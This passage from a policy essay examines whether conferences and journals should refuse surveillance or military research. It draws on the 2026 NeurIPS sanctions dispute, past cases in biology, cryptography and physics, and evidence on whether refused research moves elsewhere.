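CAST kept its measures in place after the apology, and The Wire China reported in April that Chinese researchers were still debating whether to submit. A former area chair said many of his peers had decided against it because they feared that colleagues would consider a NeurIPS paper "politically incorrect" and that it would damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different interests.

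CAST's penalties were milder than a ban. They applied only to its own funding and projects, and it would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had assessed it fairly. A professor with other money for travel could submit as before. But a young researcher might decide not to submit because they didn't know how strictly their university would follow CAST's example.

NeurIPS had a lot to lose. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest contributor to the conference that year. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which covers almost only accepted papers, counts 12,046 authors in China and 9,058 in the United States. China has about 46% of the authors in the top eight countries. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that mainland institutions account for 12% to 15% of accepted papers, which looks much too low given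 these figures.

There seems to be no count of NeurIPS 2026 submissions or acceptances by country, so the effect of the boycott is unmeasured. A fall in China's share would be hard to interpret, since papers with authors in several countries can be counted in different ways. China's share was already growing quickly, so a rise wouldn't prove that the boycott had failed.

The closest comparison is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which CCF recently moved from the top grade of its list to the second. Researchers in China still sent IJCAI more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Leiphone concluded that people may have overestimated how much CCF's grades influence authors. This is some reason to doubt that a boycott would empty NeurIPS. However, Leiphone doesn't give the previous year's figure, and a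 lower grade reduces the credit for a paper without making it politically awkward.

Chinese scientists have also kept prominent roles at NeurIPS. Yisen Wang of Peking University is one of the conference's tutorial chairs for 2026, and Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is invited to speak in Sydney on 8 December. He is the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). These roles show that relations haven't broken down, but they are little evidence of how many ordinary authors stayed away.

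The more lasting effect may be on Chinese conferences. One scientist told The Wire China that CAST and other national bodies had asked organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make the events more competitive. If those conferences grow, NeurIPS will have less influence over Chinese research on any subject, including surveillance.

### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

IEEE had faced a similar dispute seven years earlier. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. IEEE then stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals, though they could still submit their own. IEEE reasoned that reviewers see technical material before it becomes public, when export controls might still apply.

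Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, a few days after it became public, once the Commerce Department clarified that export rules didn't prevent Huawei staff from reviewing.

IEEE and NeurIPS both backed down within a week, but IEEE could rely on a government clarification. OFAC issued nothing similar in 2026, so NeurIPS had to correct its rule based on its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers this solution more fragile, because the foundation could change its mind if OFAC became stricter.

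In both cases, the organisation gave up restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary, so neither case shows that protest can change a rule that an organisation believes the law requires. A conference that excluded police laboratories on principle couldn't call its rule a mistake in the same way, and would have to decide whether to keep it during a boycott.

### Russian institutions after the invasion of Ukraine

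A few editors have excluded institutions for moral reasons. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the *Journal of Molecular Structure*, a chemistry journal published by Elsevier, stopped considering papers from authors at Russian institutions. Russian citizens working abroad could still submit.

That distinction is fair in principle, but most Russian scientists work in Russia, so a ban on Russian institutions was in practice a ban on Russians. It applied to a chemist in Novosibirsk whether or not she supported the war and whether or not her work could help the army. Thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists had signed an open letter against the war.

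Supporters of such bans, including many Ukrainian scientists, wanted to isolate a state that had started a war, not to keep dangerous methods out of print. Russian universities are part of that state, and more than 200 university rectors had signed a statement supporting the invasion. This is an argument for sanctions in general, so it would apply equally to a paper on crystals and a paper on drones.

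Most leading journals didn't follow. *Nature* condemned the invasion in an editorial but said it would keep considering papers from researchers anywhere in the world. Its editors worried that a boycott would divide the research community and restrict the exchange of knowledge.

Some members of the large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, didn't want to appear in author lists beside Russian institutes. The experiments held back papers from journals while they argued about it. They eventually compromised by naming the Russian scientists but replacing their institutes' names with a general phrase about a cooperation agreement with CERN. A machine learning conference could do the same for a police laboratory, but readers would then lose the kind of affiliation that helped Moreau find police genetics papers.

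### Sponsors

Excluding a sponsor does less harm to individuals than excluding an author, because no student loses a publication when organisers turn down a company's money. A company also decides as an institution to sponsor a conference, usually for publicity and recruitment, so it is reasonable to judge it as an institution.

Several American events dropped Palantir as a sponsor in 2019. The company sells data analysis software to armed forces and government agencies, and its customers included Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports migrants. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference ended Palantir's sponsorship in June after academics objected. In August the organisers of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in computing, dropped the company after a petition about its work for ICE. Lesbians Who Tech did the same.

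None of these events was a leading machine learning conference, and Palantir kept its government contracts. The refusals denied the company a place to recruit and a sign of approval from people it wanted to hire. That fits the arguments from complicity and norms fairly well, but it is not evidence that refusing sponsors reduces surveillance.

FAccT, an academic computing conference that selects research papers, suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. Google had recently forced out both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The dispute was about the treatment of researchers rather than surveillance or weapons, but it showed that such a conference could turn away a very large company.

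The NeurIPS Code of Ethics gives organisers little help with such decisions because it addresses authors and the people who run the conference but doesn't mention sponsors. So its weapons clause wouldn't by itself stop a missile maker from paying for a stand, even if the conference would refuse a paper on making the company's missiles deadlier.

A broad rule would be expensive for computer vision conferences, since Garcia and Katirai found that 44% of the sponsors they examined had military or surveillance ties. Organisers could begin by excluding companies that earn most of their revenue from weapons or surveillance, and publish the threshold so that the same figure applies to every company.

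Conferences would still have to decide which of a sponsor's customers are acceptable. Palantir's critics objected to its work for ICE, but the company also works for Ukraine's armed forces, so a rule on sponsors raises the same question about just wars as a rule on papers does.

### One rule for every country

American sanctions lists aren't an even-handed test, because the American government doesn't sanction its own agencies. A venue that used them would never exclude the National Security Agency or ICE, whatever they did. The lists do include some companies in friendly countries, though. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa, a spyware group with companies in Greece and Ireland.

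Governments also change these lists for reasons unrelated to research. The Commerce Department put the Chinese Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute on the Entity List in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in 2023, when the United States wanted China's help against fentanyl. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. Under its current rule, NeurIPS would have to refuse a paper on analysing war-crimes evidence if a listed prosecutor was among its authors.

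A venue could instead exclude all authors employed by police forces, intelligence agencies or armed forces in any country, but the effects would differ between countries. Chinese police colleges publish papers under their own names, while much American military research takes place at ordinary universities such as Carnegie Mellon. This rule would therefore probably affect Chinese authors more, and a rule about military funding could affect Americans more. Either rule would also exclude a military doctor's paper on detecting infections.

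A third possibility is to rely on a body outside any one government for findings of serious abuse. The UN human rights office reported in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. UN investigators have also accused Russian and Israeli forces of war crimes, and all three governments reject the findings. A venue that acted only on the findings about China would have to explain why it ignored the others. Treating them consistently would at least protect it from the charge of simply adopting American foreign policy.

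Whoever applied the test would need some authority with the people they excluded. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, most members of the foundation's 2025 board worked at institutions in the United States and allied countries, and none worked at one in mainland China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the 2026 organising committee, wrote after the dispute that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". A board with more Chinese members would have more standing to exclude a Chinese police institute, though those members might face pressure at home to vote against the exclusion.

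Organisers also have to consider whether the conference could survive a boycott. Suppose researchers in China supplied 40% of both submissions and reviewers. NeurIPS (2025) had 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions, so with four reviews per paper, each reviewer would handle about four papers. If everyone in China left, the conference would be much smaller, but each remaining reviewer's workload would stay the same. If they kept submitting but refused to review, each remaining reviewer would have between six and seven papers. CCF asked researchers to refuse both to submit and to review, but authors have more to lose by withholding a paper than by declining to review one.

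A venue can exclude a small research community much more safely than a large one. Russia isn't among the eight countries with the most authors at NeurIPS 2025. At another leading AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for more than half of all papers, according to figures in The Star's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026). If organisers only exclude institutions whose countries can't retaliate, the exclusions will depend more on the size of each research community than on what its police or army has done.

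A rule could avoid some of these problems by considering the institution and the research together. Moreau proposed something like this when he asked Wiley to consider refusing research on persecuted minorities if the authorities persecuting them had taken part in it. Such a rule would exclude a Xinjiang police study of Uyghur faces but allow a Huawei paper on wireless networks. It could also exclude a study of migrants detained by ICE if ICE took part in it and the venue accepted that ICE was abusing them. The rule would affect few authors, so a boycott over it would be harder to justify, though CAST kept up its measures even after NeurIPS narrowed its rule. It would not cover most weapons research.

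## Earlier attempts in biology, cryptography and physics

Biologists have debated for decades whether some research is too dangerous to publish. Since 2003 the editors of leading journals have said openly that they may refuse a paper because of what others could do with it, but they have hardly ever done so. They worried mainly about terrorists and often took advice from governments, whereas Yves Moreau objects to research that serves a government. Biology's experience is therefore more useful as evidence of whether editors can recognise harmful papers and keep them from spreading, and it doesn't settle whether a venue ought to refuse a police laboratory's work.

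### From Asilomar to the editors' statement of 2003

In 1974 molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could cause disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and they left biological weapons off the agenda.

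In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the world's medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines. The system has never depended on journals refusing papers. NIH still makes the guidelines a condition of its grants, as NIH (2026) explains in a summary of planned changes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards.

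Journals became more important after somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001. Two studies published in 2002 added to the alarm. In one, scientists made poliovirus artificially, and in the other, scientists compared a smallpox protein with its counterpart in the vaccine virus. In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and officials met in Washington and drew up the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003).

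Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, an official from the White House science office and another from the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had made the poliovirus, and Ariella Rosengard, who had led the smallpox study, signed too. The signatories agreed that a paper "should be modified, or not be published" if an editor concludes that its potential harm outweighs its benefits. They did not define harm, and admitted that they couldn't capture dangerous information "with lists or definitions".

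They also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The two commitments conflict whenever the dangerous part of a paper is its method. Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), urged all journals to protect sensitive information and said that one country couldn't do it alone, according to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*.

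### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person. That year two teams reported that altered versions of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both studies.

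Supporters of the research said it would help health workers recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and give governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Critics feared that somebody would use the papers to start a pandemic, or that the altered virus would escape from a laboratory.

The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts it had set up in 2004. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. This was a request, since the government had no power to order the journals to cut unclassified papers.

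Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, and Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature* and a signer of the 2003 statement, took the request seriously and delayed publication. But both wanted the government to provide a way to get the missing details to flu researchers and health officials, who would need them to watch for similar viruses in birds.

Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the full papers with only selected people. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive them, since one team worked in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. American policy made a compromise harder because the 1985 directive on fundamental research allowed the government only to leave the work open or classify it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*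 calls classification impractical in this case because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta in September, before the board made its recommendation.

On 20 January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in this kind of research. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva heard unpublished information about the experiments. They concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full once the work had been properly explained to the public.

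The advisory board met again at the end of March and reversed its decision. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board cited new information that made immediate misuse seem less likely and the benefits to public health seem greater, according to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. One member, Michael Osterholm, disagreed. In a letter to NIH that reached the press, he complained that the board had been less interested in rigorous analysis than in "how to get us out of this difficult situation".

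The Dutch government caused a further delay by requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. It granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Editors will rarely have better conditions for withholding a paper. Only two papers at two journals were involved, an expert board had examined both, the possible harm was a pandemic, and the editors were willing to cooperate. Both papers still appeared with their methods, because the people who needed the details were too many and too scattered to reach privately.

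The editors delayed publication by only about six months, but the dispute during those months led to a year's pause and to new American rules that changed how the government treated later research. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, date the rules to 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting.

A machine learning conference would face a similar difficulty if it asked authors to leave out part of a method. It could more easily ask them to publish the method but withhold the trained model or the data, since authors can decide who receives those. NeurIPS ethics reviewers have already suggested such limits on code. Withholding the model or data would help when the model is hard to reproduce, but not when a police laboratory could train its own from the published description.

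### How often journals flag or refuse papers

The bird flu case was very unusual. Rappert collected figures from journals and funders that screened research for possible misuse and found that they seldom flagged anything.

| Organisation | Period | Papers or proposals screened | Flagged | Refused over security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 papers (a sample) | 3 | 0 |
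| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 papers | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity | Up to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |

The Wellcome Trust turned down the last two proposals, but on scientific grounds. ASM's journals flagged about 0.02% of submissions, and Nature Publishing Group's flagged about 0.04%. At the higher rate, CVPR's reviewers would have flagged six of about 16,000 submissions in 2026. NeurIPS reviewers flagged 5.48% of papers in 2024, but that figure covers every kind of ethical concern.

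ASM's figure is low even though its journals screen every manuscript. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how the journals search for worrying words and the names of listed pathogens, while staff also check papers against a set of questions. The editor-in-chief reads anything flagged and can consult a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. ASM told them it had never rejected a paper or cut details over such concerns, though it had sometimes published an editorial alongside one.

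Other journals have done less. David Resnik and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that about 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers and about 9 (5.8%) had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

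These low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that editors miss them, or that authors deal with the risks before submitting. There is some evidence for the last explanation. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science with an interest in the life sciences, nearly one in six said they had changed some part of their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to respond. In 2013 the discoverers of a new type of botulinum toxin chose to withhold its genetic sequence from their published work until there was an antitoxin, and their journal agreed.

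Counting refusals also misses papers that were changed at an editor's request. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have on several occasions persuaded authors to remove or change details. Readers wouldn't normally learn of these changes, so the journals may have more influence than the table suggests.

Rappert puts more weight on how the reviews work. An editor judges one paper at a time, and the authors can nearly always point to earlier work that already revealed much of the danger. The editor must then estimate whether an unknown person will someday misuse the findings, usually without any information about that person's skills or intentions. Most reviewers assume that research has benefits but require proof of its risks, so they nearly always favor publication.

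The same reasoning would protect most machine learning papers. NeurIPS ethics reviewers have already passed a paper because its risks were common to its whole field. The case for refusal is stronger for surveillance research than for biology in one respect. Editors sometimes know exactly who wants the method, as with a Xinjiang police study, and don't have to imagine a terrorist who might use it.

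Reviewers who recognised the danger still supported publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, on another bird flu and on making horsepox virus artificially. In each case, editors, committees or outside advisers considered the risks, and the papers were published. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* recommends that journals at least publish the reviewers' comments with such papers. This would let outsiders see how editors weighed the risks, which they still mostly cannot do for papers flagged at NeurIPS.

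### American rules since 2012

The March 2012 policy applied to research that the federal government funded or carried out. It covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that might make a disease spread more easily. Agencies had to look for such projects among the work they funded and reduce the risks. In 2014 the government gave universities similar duties and paused new funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review before funding.

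A policy issued in May 2024 combined these rules and covered many more pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and required officials to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as infecting another species.

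The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might fall under the ban. If it might, a new independent board advises the funder before any money is paid. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

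The policy also bans federal funding for life science research in "countries of concern", and for such research by listed institutions and people elsewhere abroad. These bans apply regardless of the research topic, so they raise the same difficulty as the NeurIPS sanctions rule.

The new system is not yet fully working. NIH is keeping the projects it flagged in 2025 on hold until it issues its own instructions, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue those instructions, a period that ended on 17 November, though another passage allows 180 days. In November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of updates for researchers, still listed the policy among upcoming changes.

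Scientists disagree about the policy, mainly because it is so broad. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules used a limited list of pathogens, while this one considers the possible consequences of the research. Even some supporters of stricter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict.

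The paused projects show how a broad rule can stop the wrong research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said that the government should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent illness.

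### Why control moved from journals to funders

By the time an editor sees a paper, the scientists have finished the experiment. They may have discussed it at a conference, and their colleagues, reviewers and students know about it. A funder can refuse the project or change its design before anyone has created the virus.

*A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) describes how the bird flu dispute also shifted concern from biosecurity, which deals with deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which deals with accidents. An editor who refuses a paper may keep information from a terrorist, but only the laboratory, its regulators and its funders can prevent a virus from escaping during the experiment.

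Funders also have more power over scientists than journals do. Authors can send a refused paper to another journal, but few biologists can replace a large NIH grant. The 2026 policy gives journals a very small role, suggesting only that editors "could consider" reviewing the riskiest papers more strictly.

Mistaken refusals are harder to remedy when control comes early. Authors can still post a preprint if a venue wrongly refuses their paper, but if a funder wrongly refuses a project, there may never be a paper, and nobody will find out what it would have shown.

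### What biology has that machine learning lacks

The older American rules used a list of pathogens, because only a limited number of known ones could cause a catastrophe. A machine learning venue could try to list dangerous tasks. Classifying faces by ethnicity would be an obvious entry, and reviewers could recognise it in most papers. But a list that included general methods such as object detection would cover a large part of computer vision.

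Biologists also need special laboratories to work with the most dangerous pathogens. Few institutions have these laboratories, and inspectors can visit them. By contrast, a student can develop a way to track people from one camera to another on a rented computer, and people outside the project may not know about it until the paper appears.

Public funding also gives governments more control over biology than over AI, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public or non-profit bodies had funded about half of the papers they counted at AI conferences, so conditions on grants could affect much academic research. Those conditions wouldn't affect a company that pays its own researchers. The 2026 biology policy has the same gap, since it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it.

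A greater obstacle is what the funders want. NIH has good reason to stop an experiment that might cause a pandemic, but a defence ministry that pays for research on targeting wants better targeting. Funders could control surveillance and weapons research in this way only if their aims differed from those of the people who would use it. A science foundation or a university might meet that condition.

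Stanford University has tried something similar with AI grants. One of its institutes releases money for a project only after the researchers have discussed its social risks with a review panel. The panel meets them before they have built anything, so it can suggest a different dataset or partner while it is still easy to change. The panel doesn't review defence grants from outside the university.

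The American policy doesn't prohibit purely computational biology, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The restrictions begin when somebody plans to make the agent in a laboratory. Most surveillance software has no later stage at which a regulator could step in, because the trained model is already the finished tool.

The new board may check up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared no such risk, and a conference could easily copy this practice. If NeurIPS sent a few hundred randomly chosen, unflagged papers to ethics review, it could estimate how much surveillance and weapons research its reviewers and keyword searches miss.

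### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, which governments had mostly kept to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, feared that other countries would adopt codes it couldn't break.

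In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to IEEE as a private citizen, warning that researchers who presented cryptography work at its meetings might violate arms export laws. The researchers went ahead with a symposium at Cornell University that October. The following year the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

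The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes or ask them not to publish, but authors and journals would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

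Some authors did send in their papers, but the agency could not keep a method secret if anyone with a copy objected. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

In this case the state wanted secrecy and the scientists wanted to publish, while Moreau wants scientists to refuse work that a state would like to use. The scheme is still relevant to machine learning because the NSA knew what foreign governments could do, and reviewers lack that knowledge. A conference might want advice based on such knowledge on a paper about guiding drones.

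But an intelligence agency would advise in its own interest. If it liked a new way of tracking people, it might ask the researchers to keep the method secret so that only the agency could use it. That would disappoint defenders of open publication and be even worse for the people being tracked.

The dispute also shows the risk of refusing research because spies or soldiers value it. A conference with such a rule in 1977 might have rejected public-key cryptography, which was plainly useful to armed forces. The technology now protects bank payments and private messages, and makes mass surveillance harder.

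### The Physical Society of Japan

Japanese physicists did refuse to work with the military. After the Second World War many Japanese scientists regretted having served the military, and in 1950 the Science Council of Japan declared that scientists would never again do research for war. In 1966 the Physical Society of Japan held an international conference on semiconductors in Kyoto. The following year the press revealed that the US Army had helped pay for it.

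Members were angry and called an extraordinary general meeting in September 1967. They resolved that the society would not accept support from any armed forces, Japanese or foreign, or cooperate with them in any other way.

The resolution began as a rule about sponsors, but its wording was broad enough to cover papers too. The society applied it to its meetings and journals, so it could exclude physicists who had a military employer or grant even if their research had nothing to do with weapons. This was awkward in an international field because the American armed forces funded a lot of basic physics.

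In 1995 the society relaxed the rule to refuse only research that was clearly military, such as work on weapons. It no longer excluded a paper on, say, magnetism just because a defence agency had funded it.

The society had moved from judging research by who paid for it to judging it by its purpose, and its position ended up close to the current NeurIPS clause on weapons. A machine learning conference that refused all military-funded work would probably come under similar pressure sooner, because so many of its authors work at American universities that take defence money.

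The Japanese rule lasted 28 years, which shows that a large scientific society can refuse military ties and survive. But Japan's constitution renounces war, and its universities received little defence funding in those decades, so most members gave up nothing by supporting the rule. If NeurIPS or CVPR adopted a similar one, many of their authors would have to choose between a grant and a publication.

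## Does refusal change research or move it elsewhere?

The Physical Society of Japan kept its rule against military money for 28 years, but that doesn't show whether physicists gave up military grants or published in other societies' journals. The same uncertainty would apply to a machine learning venue that refused surveillance papers. The argument from credit works only if refusals reduce the amount of such research, and opponents often reply that the research will move elsewhere.

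### Four possible outcomes

After a refusal, a team can stop the research, change it, take it elsewhere or continue without publishing. The last two both count as relocation because the same research continues, but they leave different evidence.

| Outcome | What the team does | What would appear in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Research stops | Drops the problem | Fewer papers on the subject anywhere, including preprints, and no related patents or products from the team |
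| Research changes direction | Takes up another problem | The same people publish about as much as before, on other subjects |
| Research moves | Submits to another venue, or changes employer or country | Similar papers by the same people appear elsewhere |
| Research continues unpublished | Keeps its results inside a company, police force or army | Papers disappear, but patents, contracts or products continue |

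A conference that only counts its own papers before and after a new rule will see the same fall in all four cases.

Suppose a conference publishes 100 papers a year on person re-identification, and another 500 appear at other venues or as preprints. The conference then refuses all such papers. Two years later, it publishes none and 690 appear elsewhere. Someone looking only at the conference would conclude that 100 papers had disappeared, while someone who saw the total rise from 600 to 690 might conclude that the rule had no effect.

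Both would be ignoring what would have happened without the rule. Suppose papers on a similar subject, which no venue refused, grew by 20% in the same two years. Without the rule, the number of re-identification papers would then probably have grown to 720, with 120 at the conference and 600 elsewhere. On this estimate, 90 of the conference's 120 papers moved and 30 are missing. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. It can't show whether the researchers behind the 30 missing papers stopped, changed subject or carried on in private. Somebody would have to follow those researchers to find out.

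The comparison field must be one that would have grown at a similar rate but that refused researchers can't easily switch into. Vehicle tracking would be a poor comparison for tracking people, because refused authors could move to it. The rule would then increase the number of vehicle papers, making the shortfall in papers on people look larger than it was.

### Researchers kept using withdrawn datasets

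The nearest evidence in machine learning concerns datasets. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what happened after the creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M withdrew them in April 2019. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, for testing systems that track several people across multiple cameras. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, contained about 10 million images of supposed celebrities, many of them fairly ordinary people. Critics had objected that the people in both datasets hadn't consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the images in their research.

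For each dataset, Peng and colleagues collected about 1,400 papers that cited it or one of its derivatives, such as an edited copy or a model trained on the images. They read about a fifth of each collection. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Multiplying by five gives about 365 and 270 uses in the full collections, which were incomplete.

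Nearly all of this use was of derivatives rather than the withdrawn originals. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were of derivatives, including 63 of DukeMTMC-ReID, which had remained available. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses were of the original, 17 of derived datasets and 26 of trained models. Taking down a dataset's website does not remove the copies other people already have.

These counts show that researchers kept using the datasets, but they don't show whether the withdrawals reduced use. Without the withdrawals, researchers might have used DukeMTMC 150 times in the sample, for example, rather than 73. Peng and colleagues had no comparison group that could reveal such a fall. They also note that some of the 2020 papers may have been under way or under review when the datasets were withdrawn.

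The withdrawals were also a weak test of disapproval because hardly anyone expressed disapproval. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's rules on research with people, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. Neither team asked others to stop using the images. The creators of another dataset, Tiny Images, did ask people to stop using it and to delete their copies.

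Later evidence is limited. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 Peng and colleagues had found. Use may really have declined, but the two teams searched differently. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that the field still had no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that withdrawn datasets commonly remained in use, including in peer-reviewed papers.

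CVPR's current rule is a better test, since a venue made it and it names DukeMTMC-ReID, the derivative that most of the papers used. But every author could obey it and still do the same research with other images. Peng and colleagues quote one paper that tested its method on DukeMTMC and three other large re-identification datasets. A rule about data can improve how researchers treat the people they film without reducing research on tracking people.

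Acharya and colleagues' count of surveillance papers stops in 2019, so somebody would need to extend it to see whether interest in the subject itself has fallen. Even then, slower growth after 2020 could have many causes, and the pandemic also gave researchers a new reason to work on recognising people in masks. So few papers cover recognising ethnicity from faces that two or three more in a year could look like a trend.

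### What retractions do to neighbouring research

Studies in other sciences do have comparison groups. One is about retractions, which journals can issue themselves. Two others, on stem cells and dangerous pathogens, are about government funding and law, which conferences don't control.

In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues examined 1,104 retractions in biomedicine. They used PubMed, a database of medical research, to find earlier papers by other people on the same subject as each retracted paper. They compared citations to about 60,000 of these related papers with citations to about 110,000 papers printed next to them in the same journals. After a retraction, the related papers lost about 6% of their citations relative to the others, and the loss grew over time.

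The effect depended on why the paper was retracted. Azoulay and colleagues sorted the cases by whether other scientists could still rely on the findings, leaving out 24 for which they could find no retraction notice. In 589 cases the findings were no longer reliable, usually because of fraud or a serious mistake, and related papers lost about 6% of their citations. In 289 cases the findings were doubtful, and related papers lost about 9%. In another 202 the findings still stood, and related papers lost none.

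That last group is closest to the retractions Yves Moreau has obtained. It includes papers whose authors had published apparently valid data without permission, and papers that a publisher had printed twice by mistake. The retracted papers themselves lost about 38% of their citations. If the same is true in machine learning, retracting a sound paper on recognising Uyghur faces would reduce the credit its authors receive but wouldn't lead other researchers to leave the subject.

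Azoulay and colleagues also found that the number of new papers in the affected fields fell, and that funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more. Refusal may not have either effect, because this part of the study covered only retractions of worthless findings. Scientists have more reason to leave a field when its results turn out to be false than when the results are true and somebody objects to how the police might use them.

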